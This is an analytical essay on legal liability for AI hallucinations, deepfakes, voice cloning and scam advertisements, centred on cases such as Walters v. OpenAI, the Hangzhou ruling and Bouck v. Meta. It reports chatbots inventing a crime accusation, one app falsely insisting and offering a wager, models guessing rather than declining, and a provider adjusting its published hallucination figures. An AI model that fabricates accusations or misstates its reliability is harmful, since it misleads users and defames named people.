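Overlooking a mark is stronger evidence of carelessness than missing an unmarked deepfake, because marks are much easier to find. Free tools found them in the September test, and rival platforms labelled many of the same files. Reading a standard mark easily passes the cost test. It costs little per upload and rarely flags a genuine photograph, unless someone has deliberately added a false mark or made a trivial AI edit. Finding an unmarked deepfake requires a detector that may also flag many real pictures.

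A court or regulator should therefore find out which marks the file contained when it reached the platform. That will often be impossible if the platform removed them while processing the upload. Platforms could solve this by checking each file for marks before compressing it and by keeping a record of the result. They could also preserve the metadata, as California will require where feasible.

A news editor who receives a dramatic picture can ask for the original file and test it with the free C2PA, Google and OpenAI tools in a few minutes. If she skips this check and the file contains a plain record of AI generation, it's hard to argue that she was careful. If the tools find nothing, she still has to establish where the picture came from.

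YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system added, but not one based on more reliable signals. This lets creators correct the detector's mistakes, but it also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels, so YouTube would need to review removals on posts where a deepfake could do serious harm.

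## Whether warnings and safeguards are enough for AI model providers

AI model providers do not read their systems' answers before users do. They rely on warnings that an answer may be wrong and on safeguards that make wrong answers less common. In 2025, courts in the US state of Georgia and in Hangzhou, China, ruled for providers that had used both. Neither claimant could prove that the false answer had harmed him, so the rulings do not fully settle whether warnings and safeguards are enough. Tests from autumn 2026 show that some companies' systems make up answers far more often than others'.

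### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, accused Washington state's attorney general of harassing it. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not go online or retrieve documents. Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary saying that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, whom it described as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzlement. Walters was a radio host with two nationally syndicated programmes, and the lawsuit did not accuse him of anything.

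Riehl was well placed to doubt the summary. He had the complaint and a press release about it, he sat on the foundation's board, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false, and he did not publish it, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. She held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors, and the lawsuit was more recent than the information in ChatGPT's training data. She also held that Walters had not proved negligence, let alone the actual malice he needed to prove as a public figure. Lastly, she held that he could not recover any damages, because he admitted he had suffered no harm and had never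 asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages.

According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had suggested before the ruling that its outputs could never really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". The judge's reasoning was much narrower because it depended on what this particular reader knew. It might not apply to an employer who asked ChatGPT about a job applicant and believed the answer.

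### Why the negligence claim failed

Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent errors. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led its industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters did not try to rebut this.

Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce false statements. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability. She was right, but Walters could have made a better argument by naming a precaution that OpenAI had left out. ChatGPT had already told Riehl that it could not open the link. A system that has not received a document should refuse to summarise it, however often the user asks. If Walters had brought evidence that OpenAI could have built in such a refusal in 2023 at a reasonable cost, he would have had an ordinary negligence claim.

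In a filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters also used the warnings against OpenAI, arguing that a company that repeatedly tells users its statements are unreliable must know it is circulating false information. But this general knowledge doesn't establish actual malice, which concerns the particular statement, and nobody at OpenAI had heard of the embezzlement claim when ChatGPT produced it. If general warnings proved malice, providers would be safer giving none. General knowledge is more relevant to negligence, because a company that knows its product sometimes falsely accuses people of crimes has a reason to look for ways to prevent it.

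The law professor Eric Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but the court's reasoning on negligence worried him. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he observes that OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard" and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies with less money may not. He also expects expensive arguments about which companies belong to the industry and whether a defendant should have adopted a newer method that works better than the usual one.

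*The T.J. Hooper* partly answers Goldman, because it allows a court to find a whole trade careless. But a claimant still has to show the court a better precaution, and providers hold most of the evidence about what works.

### The Hangzhou case

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a Chinese newspaper report by Song and Wu (2026), when Liang objected, the app repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he gave it information from the university's website, the app said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim in December 2025. Neither side appealed.

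The court held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own. The company had not used the app to make the promise either, and users could not reasonably rely on a promise that the app had generated at random.

The false information raised the harder question of whether strict liability for defective products should apply. The court decided that it should not, because the app was a service. The app has no single purpose by which to judge its quality, its answers are not usually highly dangerous, and the provider has limited ability to foresee or control them. The court also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry.

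Liang therefore had to prove fault, and the court divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

- It must strictly review its output for toxic, harmful and illegal content.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings at the right moment when a question concerns someone's safety or property.
- It must use the accuracy measures that are standard in the industry, so that the service is about as reliable as the market average.

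In comments published with Song and Wu's report, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that under the first duty, a provider is at fault if illegal content appears at all. The last duty only requires the provider to use reasonable methods, and a false answer does not by itself prove a breach.

A court found that a Chinese AI service provider had done enough to guard against hallucinations in an app that mainly wrote text and retrieved information. The provider had placed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had built the app to look up sources before answering. The court would expect more from services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

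The court did not require the company to check the accuracy of every answer. A general-purpose app receives a huge number of unpredictable questions on every subject, and the court considered reviewing all the answers to be beyond current technology. Chinese rules on generative AI require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but do not require them to guarantee it.

The ruling probably applies less to defamation than it first appears. Liang claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money on checking and on the lawsuit, but he had no evidence of either loss. The court also noted that he alleged purely financial harm, not injury to a personality right, and that it therefore had to consider how careful the company had been to decide whether its conduct was unlawful at all. Reputation is a personality right in Chinese law, so someone the app had falsely called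 an embezzler would start from a stronger position.

### Do users heed warnings?

Both courts gave warnings considerable weight. A judge of the Hangzhou court later said that the public should treat AI as a tool for finding information, not as an authority, and should check its answers against several sources. This is good advice, but a court that relies on warnings needs to know how many people follow such advice.

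Lawyers have a strict duty to check citations, so they should be among the most careful users of AI. Yet by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 cases in US courts in which filings cited material that AI had made up, about eight times as many as a year before (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). The cases show that many errors go uncaught despite warnings, professional duties and the threat of fines. The share of lawyers who fail to check is unknown, because nobody knows how many used AI and caught the errors.

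Ordinary users have less reason to check, and seldom open the sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in about 1% of visits. Some may have already known the subject or opened an ordinary search result instead, but the figure strongly supports the Munich court's refusal to rely on users to check AI Overviews.

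The wording and timing of a warning also matter. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" appears beside true and false answers alike, so it does not help users decide which to check. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a mock AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. This evidence supports the Hangzhou court's requirement of specific warnings at the right moment more than the Georgia court's reliance on general ones. However, Riehl had also received a specific warning in the Georgia case, when ChatGPT told him that it could not open the link.

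General warnings may also become less effective as AI improves, because a user who has received two hundred correct answers in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one. In an article on the media law blog Inforrm, the lawyer Nataly Tedone argues that people will increasingly take AI answers as accurate whatever the disclaimer says, which would make the Georgia court's view of the reader harder to defend.

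A warning also goes to the user, who may not be the person a false claim harms. Liang used the app himself and could decide how far to trust it, but Walters had no say in what Riehl asked or believed. A newspaper could not escape liability for a false accusation by printing on every page that some of its stories are wrong. A warning can reduce the harm to the accused person if it makes readers doubt the claim, but it is a weak reason to excuse a provider from preventing the claim.

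### Declining to answer

The most direct safeguard is for the system to respond "I don't know" when its answer is likely to be wrong. A provider can ask the model the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies conflict. It can also train the model to decline questions it is unlikely to answer correctly, which requires deciding how bad a wrong answer is.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

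p > k / (1 + k)

If errors carry no penalty, even a 5% chance of being right justifies a guess. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should be more than 99% sure before making it.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that every major test had encouraged guessing by rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones. It therefore created AA-Omniscience, a test that asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all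 responses that were not fully correct.

### How much providers differ

In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). (Voss gives 4.2% for Carbon, apparently by mistake.) OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse, at 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

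The rate leaves out the questions that the model gets right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. The table shows what would happen with 100 questions. The firm published the accuracy of the two Gemini models, and the row for Claude follows from its overall score of 48.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 |
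| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude gives about seven more right answers than Carbon and about a dozen more wrong ones. That trade-off may be good for someone doing a pub quiz, but it is terrible for someone asking whether a new tenant has a criminal record. A model with little knowledge can also easily achieve a low rate by often declining to answer. On an earlier version of the questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

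The comparison is not perfectly even. The firm tested the Gemini models at "high" effort and the others at "max". Effort settings control how much computation a model spends before it answers, and each company defines the labels for itself. The settings may explain some of the difference between 4% and 59%, though probably not most of it. Both Gemini models were also available only to selected users when the firm tested them in the autumn. The questions test general knowledge, so the results do not directly measure how often a model invents crimes.

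Even so, the figures make the Hangzhou court's standard of average reliability hard to apply. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, Opus 5.5, Carbon and Argon average 31%, and none of the four is close to that. If a court weighted the average by number of users, the largest provider would have the most influence over the standard used to judge it, which is very close to Goldman's concern.

The figures also change quickly. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported hallucination rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Google's rate then fell sharply and OpenAI's fell too, while Anthropic's rose. These comparisons are approximate, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October. But if Google could cut its rate that much within months, another large provider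 would struggle to argue that a rate of 50% is technically unavoidable. It could still argue that its users prefer more right answers, but although that is a reasonable choice for quiz questions, it is a poor one when the answer might accuse someone.

A provider's own measurements may look very different. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, briefly changed the figure to 2%, then restored it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the company's technical documentation gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to make the numbers its best estimate.

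The 4.2% is compatible with the 50% that Artificial Analysis found for the same model, because the two tests measure different things. But a court that heard only OpenAI's figure, as the Georgia court heard only OpenAI's expert, would get a much more favourable impression of the model. A claimant today could use the independent results to show what other companies achieve, which is the kind of evidence Walters lacked.

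### Answering from sources

The Hangzhou court gave the provider credit for using retrieval-augmented generation. The system first searches for relevant pages, then adds passages from them to the user's question and instructs the model to answer from those passages. The model doesn't have to rely on information from its training, and the user gets links to check.

Models can follow a text closely when they have the right one. The company Vectara tests this by giving a model a document to summarise and measuring how often the summary adds something unsupported. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that model's result as of October 2025.

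Finding and using the right documents is harder. In the same month, the European Broadcasting Union published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. That figure covers many problems besides invented facts, including missing context and opinions presented as fact, and the assistants have changed since. Still, a provider has to do more than let its system search the web. The Google systems in the Munich and Aachen cases used web pages and still attributed other people's misconduct to the claimants.

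A second model can then compare the output with its sources, as the Munich court expected Google to do. Professional users already demand this kind of check. Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey run a test of AI legal work in which graders compare every document the AI produces with its sources. Work that contains even one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other requirements.

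### Checking accusations against named people

The Hangzhou court was right that no provider can verify every answer, but a provider can identify the answers most likely to seriously harm someone. A filter would look for a real person's name together with an accusation of a crime or serious misconduct, then search for a source that makes the same accusation about the same person. If it found none, the system would remove the claim or add a note that no supporting source was found.

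The cost depends almost entirely on how many answers need the search. Suppose the checking model reads 3,000 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) and writes 200. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so one check would cost 0.8 cents. A provider that gives a billion answers a day would spend $8 million a day checking all of them. If only one answer in a thousand accuses a named person, checking just those answers would cost $8,000 a day, plus the cost of the searches and of a small program to find the answers that need checking.

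This filter would have stopped the false claim about Walters, because no document supported it. Unlike a list of reported falsehoods, it would also cover accusations that nobody has reported yet, such as the new ones that kept appearing in *Starbuck v. Google*. Like any comparison with sources, it could confuse two similar people, and it might refuse to discuss a true local scandal that never reached the internet. It would also have to exempt fiction, so that a novelist could write about an invented embezzler. Providers have published little about how often such filters fail, so a court would need the provider's own test results to decide whether leaving one out was careless.

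An AI system can handle some requests carefully without a filter. If a user asks for a summary of a lawsuit from a link the system cannot open, it is enough for the system to say that it cannot open the link.

### Consent in voice and image cloning tools

Tools that copy a voice or face need to check identity and consent, since a perfectly accurate copy may be the most harmful kind. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports published tests of six voice-cloning products. Four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. Users typically only had to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. Another company, Descript, required the speaker to read out a consent statement.

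A fraudster can simply tick a box. A voice-cloning tool can do much better by asking the user to read a random sentence aloud and comparing that voice with the recording to be cloned. This would take an honest user perhaps half a minute. Face-cloning tools can similarly ask for a live video, but determined attackers may get past this. OpenAI's video app Sora required such a check before putting a person's likeness into videos, and the detection company Reality Defender said in October 2025 that it had defeated the check within 24 hours. A live check is therefore a sensible minimum, and a provider that offers convincing copies of real people also has to keep testing the check against the newest fakes.

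## What ad networks can check about advertisers and advertisements

A fraudster who has deepfaked a doctor's face can quickly reach an audience by buying advertisements, which makes him the ad network's customer. The network can check who he is, how he is paying and where his advertisement leads, even if no detector can recognise the deepfake. American courts have so far paid less attention to these checks than to who wrote the advertisement.

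### How an advertisement reaches a user

In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought test advertisements from Meta. The ads asked people if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which would turn $100 into about $14,000 in a year. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces his account and Reuters' wider investigation of Meta's internal documents.

A customer can buy most advertisements with only a user account, which requires an email address or telephone number, a name and a date of birth. The customer uploads pictures and text, chooses the countries and sets a budget, and then software reviews the advertisement. Horwitz's advertisements began to pass this review within 20 minutes. Approved advertisements compete in automated auctions for space in users' feeds. Meta's systems try to match them to each user's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam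 is likely to see more. Horwitz's advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen enquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work.

Horwitz told the people who wrote to him that he was a reporter. A real fraudster would have sent them to a website or a private chat group and taken their money there.

### Checks that work on a perfect deepfake

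Before an advertiser's first advertisement runs, the ad network can ask for a passport or company registration and compare the document with live video of the account holder. It can also confirm that the payment card belongs to the same person and check whether any banned account has used it.

An ad network can open the page that an advertisement links to. It should check the page again after approval, because a fraudster can show reviewers a harmless page and replace it later. A private WhatsApp group is harder to inspect, but an investment advertisement that leads only to a private chat is a warning sign.

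If an advertisement claims an endorsement, the network can ask the supposed endorser to confirm it. One advertisement in the American lawsuits showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, but came from an account called "AI Investment". An email to the bank would have exposed the false endorsement. Software can find such cases by comparing faces in advertisements with pictures of well-known people, and Singapore has begun to require facial recognition for this purpose. Face matching works better as deepfakes improve, because a more convincing copy is easier to match to the real person.

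An advertisement's claims can also reveal fraud. The Subramanian advertisement promised returns of 30 to 40% a day, which no legitimate investment pays. For financial services, the network can ask for the advertiser's licence number and look it up in the regulator's public register.

A detector of AI-generated content would be less useful here, since it might pass an ad featuring a fake doctor and flag an honest shop's AI-made picture of its own shoes.

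### Rented accounts and false documents

An identity check shows who controls an account, but that person may not be behind the advertisement. Reuters found that Meta sold most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies. These agencies let smaller agencies use their accounts, and the smaller agencies rented them out. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz told three of the smaller agencies that he meant to break Meta's rules, and each still set up an account for him for $30 or less plus a commission, payable in cryptocurrency.

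The rented accounts were especially valuable because when Meta's software flagged an advertisement from a top agency, Meta left it running until a person had reviewed it. That review might take days or never happen. Consultants Meta had hired also found that people were trading stolen accounts, and that fraudsters were using AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them.

An advertiser's size did not guarantee that it was legitimate either. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers in 2024, although Meta found that more than half of the company's advertisements broke the rules on deceptive practices. Reuters tried to visit the company's registered address and found that the address did not exist. Meta says it has since cut ties with the company.

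A network can reduce these problems by checking the business that an advertisement promotes as well as the account that pays for it, and by penalising agencies whose customers turn out to be fraudsters. It could easily afford to send somebody to the address of any of its 200 largest customers. A stolen account is harder to catch because the owner's documents are genuine, so the best clue is a change in behaviour. If a bakery in Leeds starts advertising cryptocurrency in Brazil, the network should ask the owner for a new live check before running any advertisements.

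### How certain Meta had to be

According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, worth about $7 billion a year. Its software calculated the probability that each advertiser was a fraudster, but Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. It charged suspects below that threshold more in the auctions.

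A simple version of the cost test shows how demanding that threshold is. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, L the loss if a fraudster stays and V the loss from banning an honest advertiser. A ban prevents more harm than it causes if

p·L > (1−p)·V

If a network is 95% sure that an advertiser is a fraudster, the expected harm from banning it equals the expected harm from not banning it only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudster keep advertising. A wrongful ban can badly hurt a small business that finds its customers on Facebook, but it is hard to believe that the difference is that large. When the network is less sure, it can pause the account and ask for documents. Charging suspected fraudsters higher prices should reduce the number of scam advertisements, but Meta also earns more from each one it still shows.

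Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that in tests, the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025.

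Those results probably reflect real progress, but they don't show how much fraud remains. One advertisement can appear millions of times before Meta removes it. Users may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users.

### The price of checking everyone

According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that it would also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue as unverified advertisers disappeared. One supplier quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, although it could have introduced the checks in any country within six weeks.

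4.8% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion is about $7.9 billion. Some of that money comes from fraudsters, and a cost test should leave that part out. It should count the fee, the delay and the honest advertisers who give up.

In Meta's tests, verifying advertisers immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29%. If it also cut losses by 29%, a $20 check would pay for itself when the average unverified advertiser causes more than about $69 of losses. The average would reach $69 if one advertiser in 1,000 cheated people out of $69,000 and the rest were honest. Investors in one American case say they lost more than $300 million, so the check looks like good value even if delays double its cost.

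Universal verification is also clearly feasible. Google began introducing it in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools, and that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from verified advertisers. He is right that verification isn't enough alone, since Meta found that verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

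### What happened in Taiwan

Taiwan offers the best evidence on compulsory verification. Before the new rules there, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan broke at least one of the company's rules against false advertising or banned goods. The government first told platforms to verify financial advertisers, then extended the duty to all advertisers because it was dissatisfied with Meta's response. Meta rushed to comply after its staff wrote that each unverified scam advertisement would bring a $180,000 fine and calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan.

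Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and those impersonating people fell by 94%, compared with a 29% fall in Meta's tests. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan Meta's advertisements, opened a portal for public reports and set up partnerships to detect scams, so the falls were not due to verification alone.

A regulator would learn more about scams from a random sample of the advertisements that users saw than from searching a company's public library of advertisements. In Japan, Meta's staff repeatedly searched the company's library for the words that regulators were likely to use, and deleted the scams they found. Stone pointed out that this removed the advertisements from Meta's services as well, but it also made the library's search results look better.

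Some of the fraud moved to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere. According to a Meta document, revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" in this way. The document added, "This would go for harm as well." This is a strong argument for verifying advertisers everywhere, because a country that acts alone shifts some of its fraud to others.

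### Bouck and Suddeth

In the United States, victims have first had to overcome Section 230 immunity. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg reached opposite results in two such cases against Meta on 24 March 2026.

The investors in *Bouck v. Meta* clicked on advertisements in which Subramanian and other finance celebrities seemed to endorse investment groups. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), fake advisers in WhatsApp groups then persuaded the investors to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese company. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days while the fraudsters' partners sold their own shares, then fell to 15 cents the next day.

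The investors alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, an AI tool that rewrites advertisements and alters their pictures, and that at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisements had appeared. Seeborg cited Horwitz's experiment, in which the reporter supplied only a question about weekly returns and the tool suggested promising "steady weekly income with our proven system". He reasoned that if Meta's tools had written some of the false statements in the same way, those statements were partly Meta's own and Section 230 did not protect them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) includes long extracts from the ruling.

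Meta also said it had not known what the advertisements contained, because it relied heavily on automated review. Seeborg called this "confounding" and reasoned that Meta could not choose to use software and then plead ignorance. He thought the advertisements were so absurd that, if they had passed the review, a jury could infer actual knowledge.

Two law professors criticised this part of the ruling. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says the judge never properly considered when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that the ruling punishes Meta for having automated review instead of none. They are right about knowledge, because if a failed review counts as knowledge, a network can protect itself by reviewing nothing. Negligence is a better basis for the claim,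 because a network with no review at all would look even more careless. Seeborg also let the investors' negligence claim proceed, and it is hard to call a review reasonable if it approves an ad promising 30% a day.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, financial professionals sued Meta over advertisements in which fraudsters had impersonated them. They argued that Meta had helped to develop the advertisements by using algorithms to show them to more people, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). Judge Seeborg held that these tools were neutral and that the fraudsters alone had chosen the names, faces and invented quotations, so Section 230 barred most of the claims. He allowed the professionals to amend their complaint, but Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*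 (2026) reported that by August Meta was again relying on Section 230 immunity.

The two rulings are consistent, but they are a poor guide to what a network should check. Meta may keep its immunity if a fraudster uploads a finished deepfake but lose it if the fraudster uses Meta's tool to improve a crude advertisement. Yet the finished deepfake could easily be more dangerous, and verifying the advertiser would have cost Meta the same in either case.

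### Is an AI tool neutral?

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that Meta should have kept its immunity in *Bouck*. They reason that a generative tool is as neutral as one that suggests keywords, because its output depends on what the advertiser enters and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. They also warn that treating Meta as an advertisement's creator, rather than a contributor, could expose the company to claims that require no proof of knowledge or intent.

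The argument is convincing for a tool that crops a picture or changes a background, but much weaker when the tool adds a factual claim. Horwitz had not said that he had a "proven system", and nobody at Meta had any reason to think he had one. A human copywriter who made up that phrase would also be following the client's wishes, but would still have written it. Meta could also avoid much of the risk, with little effect on businesses such as shoe shops, by stopping the tool from writing promises about investment returns or health unless the advertiser has proved that it is licensed to sell such products.

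*Bouck* is a ruling on allegations, and other courts don't have to follow it. Nobody has yet proved which words Meta's tools wrote.

### Securities law and missing records

On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case under a 1998 statute that bars large class actions based on state law if they allege false statements in connection with buying or selling certain securities. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements that drew them in, but the same argument brought their case under the statute. On 17 July another judge in the same court held that the statute also barred two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, according to Goldman.

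These rulings do not change the March decision on immunity, and they would not prevent a claim about a fake weight-loss remedy. Investors could also sue under federal securities law. The law professor Seth Oranburg suggests in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that a platform may legally be the "maker" of a statement if its AI has ultimate authority over the content. No court has decided this. Goldman doubts that the *Bouck* investors will bring a securities claim, because such claims are hard to plead.

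*Forrest v. Meta* avoids the problem because it is one man's claim about his own likeness. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, is suing over advertisements that have used his image since 2019 to promote bogus cryptocurrency investments. In 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts let the case continue because the two sides disagreed about how much Meta's tools had shaped the advertisements.

Some of the records that could settle this are missing. On 10 August 2026, Pitts found that Meta could have kept data showing the final form of the advertisements but chose not to, although Forrest's lawyers had put it on notice in 2019. Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) reports that the sanctions bar Meta from arguing that Forrest needed its data to prove his case, and require the jury to treat each missing record as an instance in which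 Meta's tools helped to create the advertisement. Meta must also pay Forrest's fees and costs.

B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026) reported that Pitts found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm, and that a hearing on immunity was likely by the end of the year. The sanctions seem fair, because only the network can record what its software did to an advertisement, and without sanctions it could benefit from losing that evidence.

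### Suing over Meta's own promises

Other cases focus on what Meta told its users. In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., under the city's consumer protection law, accusing it of misleading people about the safety of its services. Ben Winters, who works for the group, writes in *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit* (Winters, 2026) that Meta relied on Section 230 and on its terms of service, which do not guarantee that its products will always be safe.

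The group's theory has the advantage of not depending on who wrote the advertisements. But Seeborg rejected a similar claim in *Suddeth*, a decision the Washington court is free to disagree with. He held that Section 230 covered complaints about Meta's statements on safety and its failure to fight known scams. He also rejected claims for breach of contract, because Meta made no specific promises in its terms.

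Governments have also sued Meta over scam advertisements. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Santa Clara County in California sued in May, and that on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to do so. Rhode Island's examples include an advertisement that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the advertisements and a court-appointed monitor. The monitor could be the most useful of these, because someone outside Meta would then see how well its checks worked.

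A duty of reasonable care would require much less than keeping all misleading content from users. In September Meta told a court, correctly, that its terms did not promise that "impossible task", according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

### Duties in Europe and Australia

EU law does not yet require networks to verify every advertiser. *Russmedia* requires identity checks for marketplace advertisements that contain sensitive data, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to show who is behind each advertisement, though this does little good if the advertiser gave a false name. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would let banks that refund a fraud victim recover the money from a platform that had been told about the fraudulent material and left it up. The largest platforms would also have to check that financial advertisers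 are authorised.

This combines a duty to act after notice with an advance check in the field where fraud is common and a public register makes checking easy. It also makes the company that sold the advertisement cover part of the victims' losses. Meta's staff had calculated that liability for scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, more than four times its estimate for setting up verification worldwide.

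Britain and Australia rely more on general duties of care. The UK's Online Safety Act gives the largest social media and search services a duty to use proportionate systems against fraudulent paid advertisements and to remove them quickly once they know of them. The duty depends on a register of those services, which the regulator Ofcom took much longer to prepare than its rules on illegal posts. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in 2025, requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government chose to start with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms.

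Taiwan's rule was cruder than these duties but easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a network verified an advertiser without deciding whether the network's whole system was reasonable.

### Paying for AI-generated sites

Ad networks also choose whom they pay. A website owner signs up with a network and adds its code to the site, and advertisers often don't know that their money goes there. A 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, and that 15% of the money went to sites built mainly to attract advertising.

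Generative AI makes it very cheap to fill such sites with content. In June 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found ads from 141 well-known brands on AI-generated sites. Google had delivered more than 90% of those ads, even though its rules already barred advertising on pages of spammy automatically generated text, so the problem was enforcement. These figures are old, but the incentive that drove BNN still exists.

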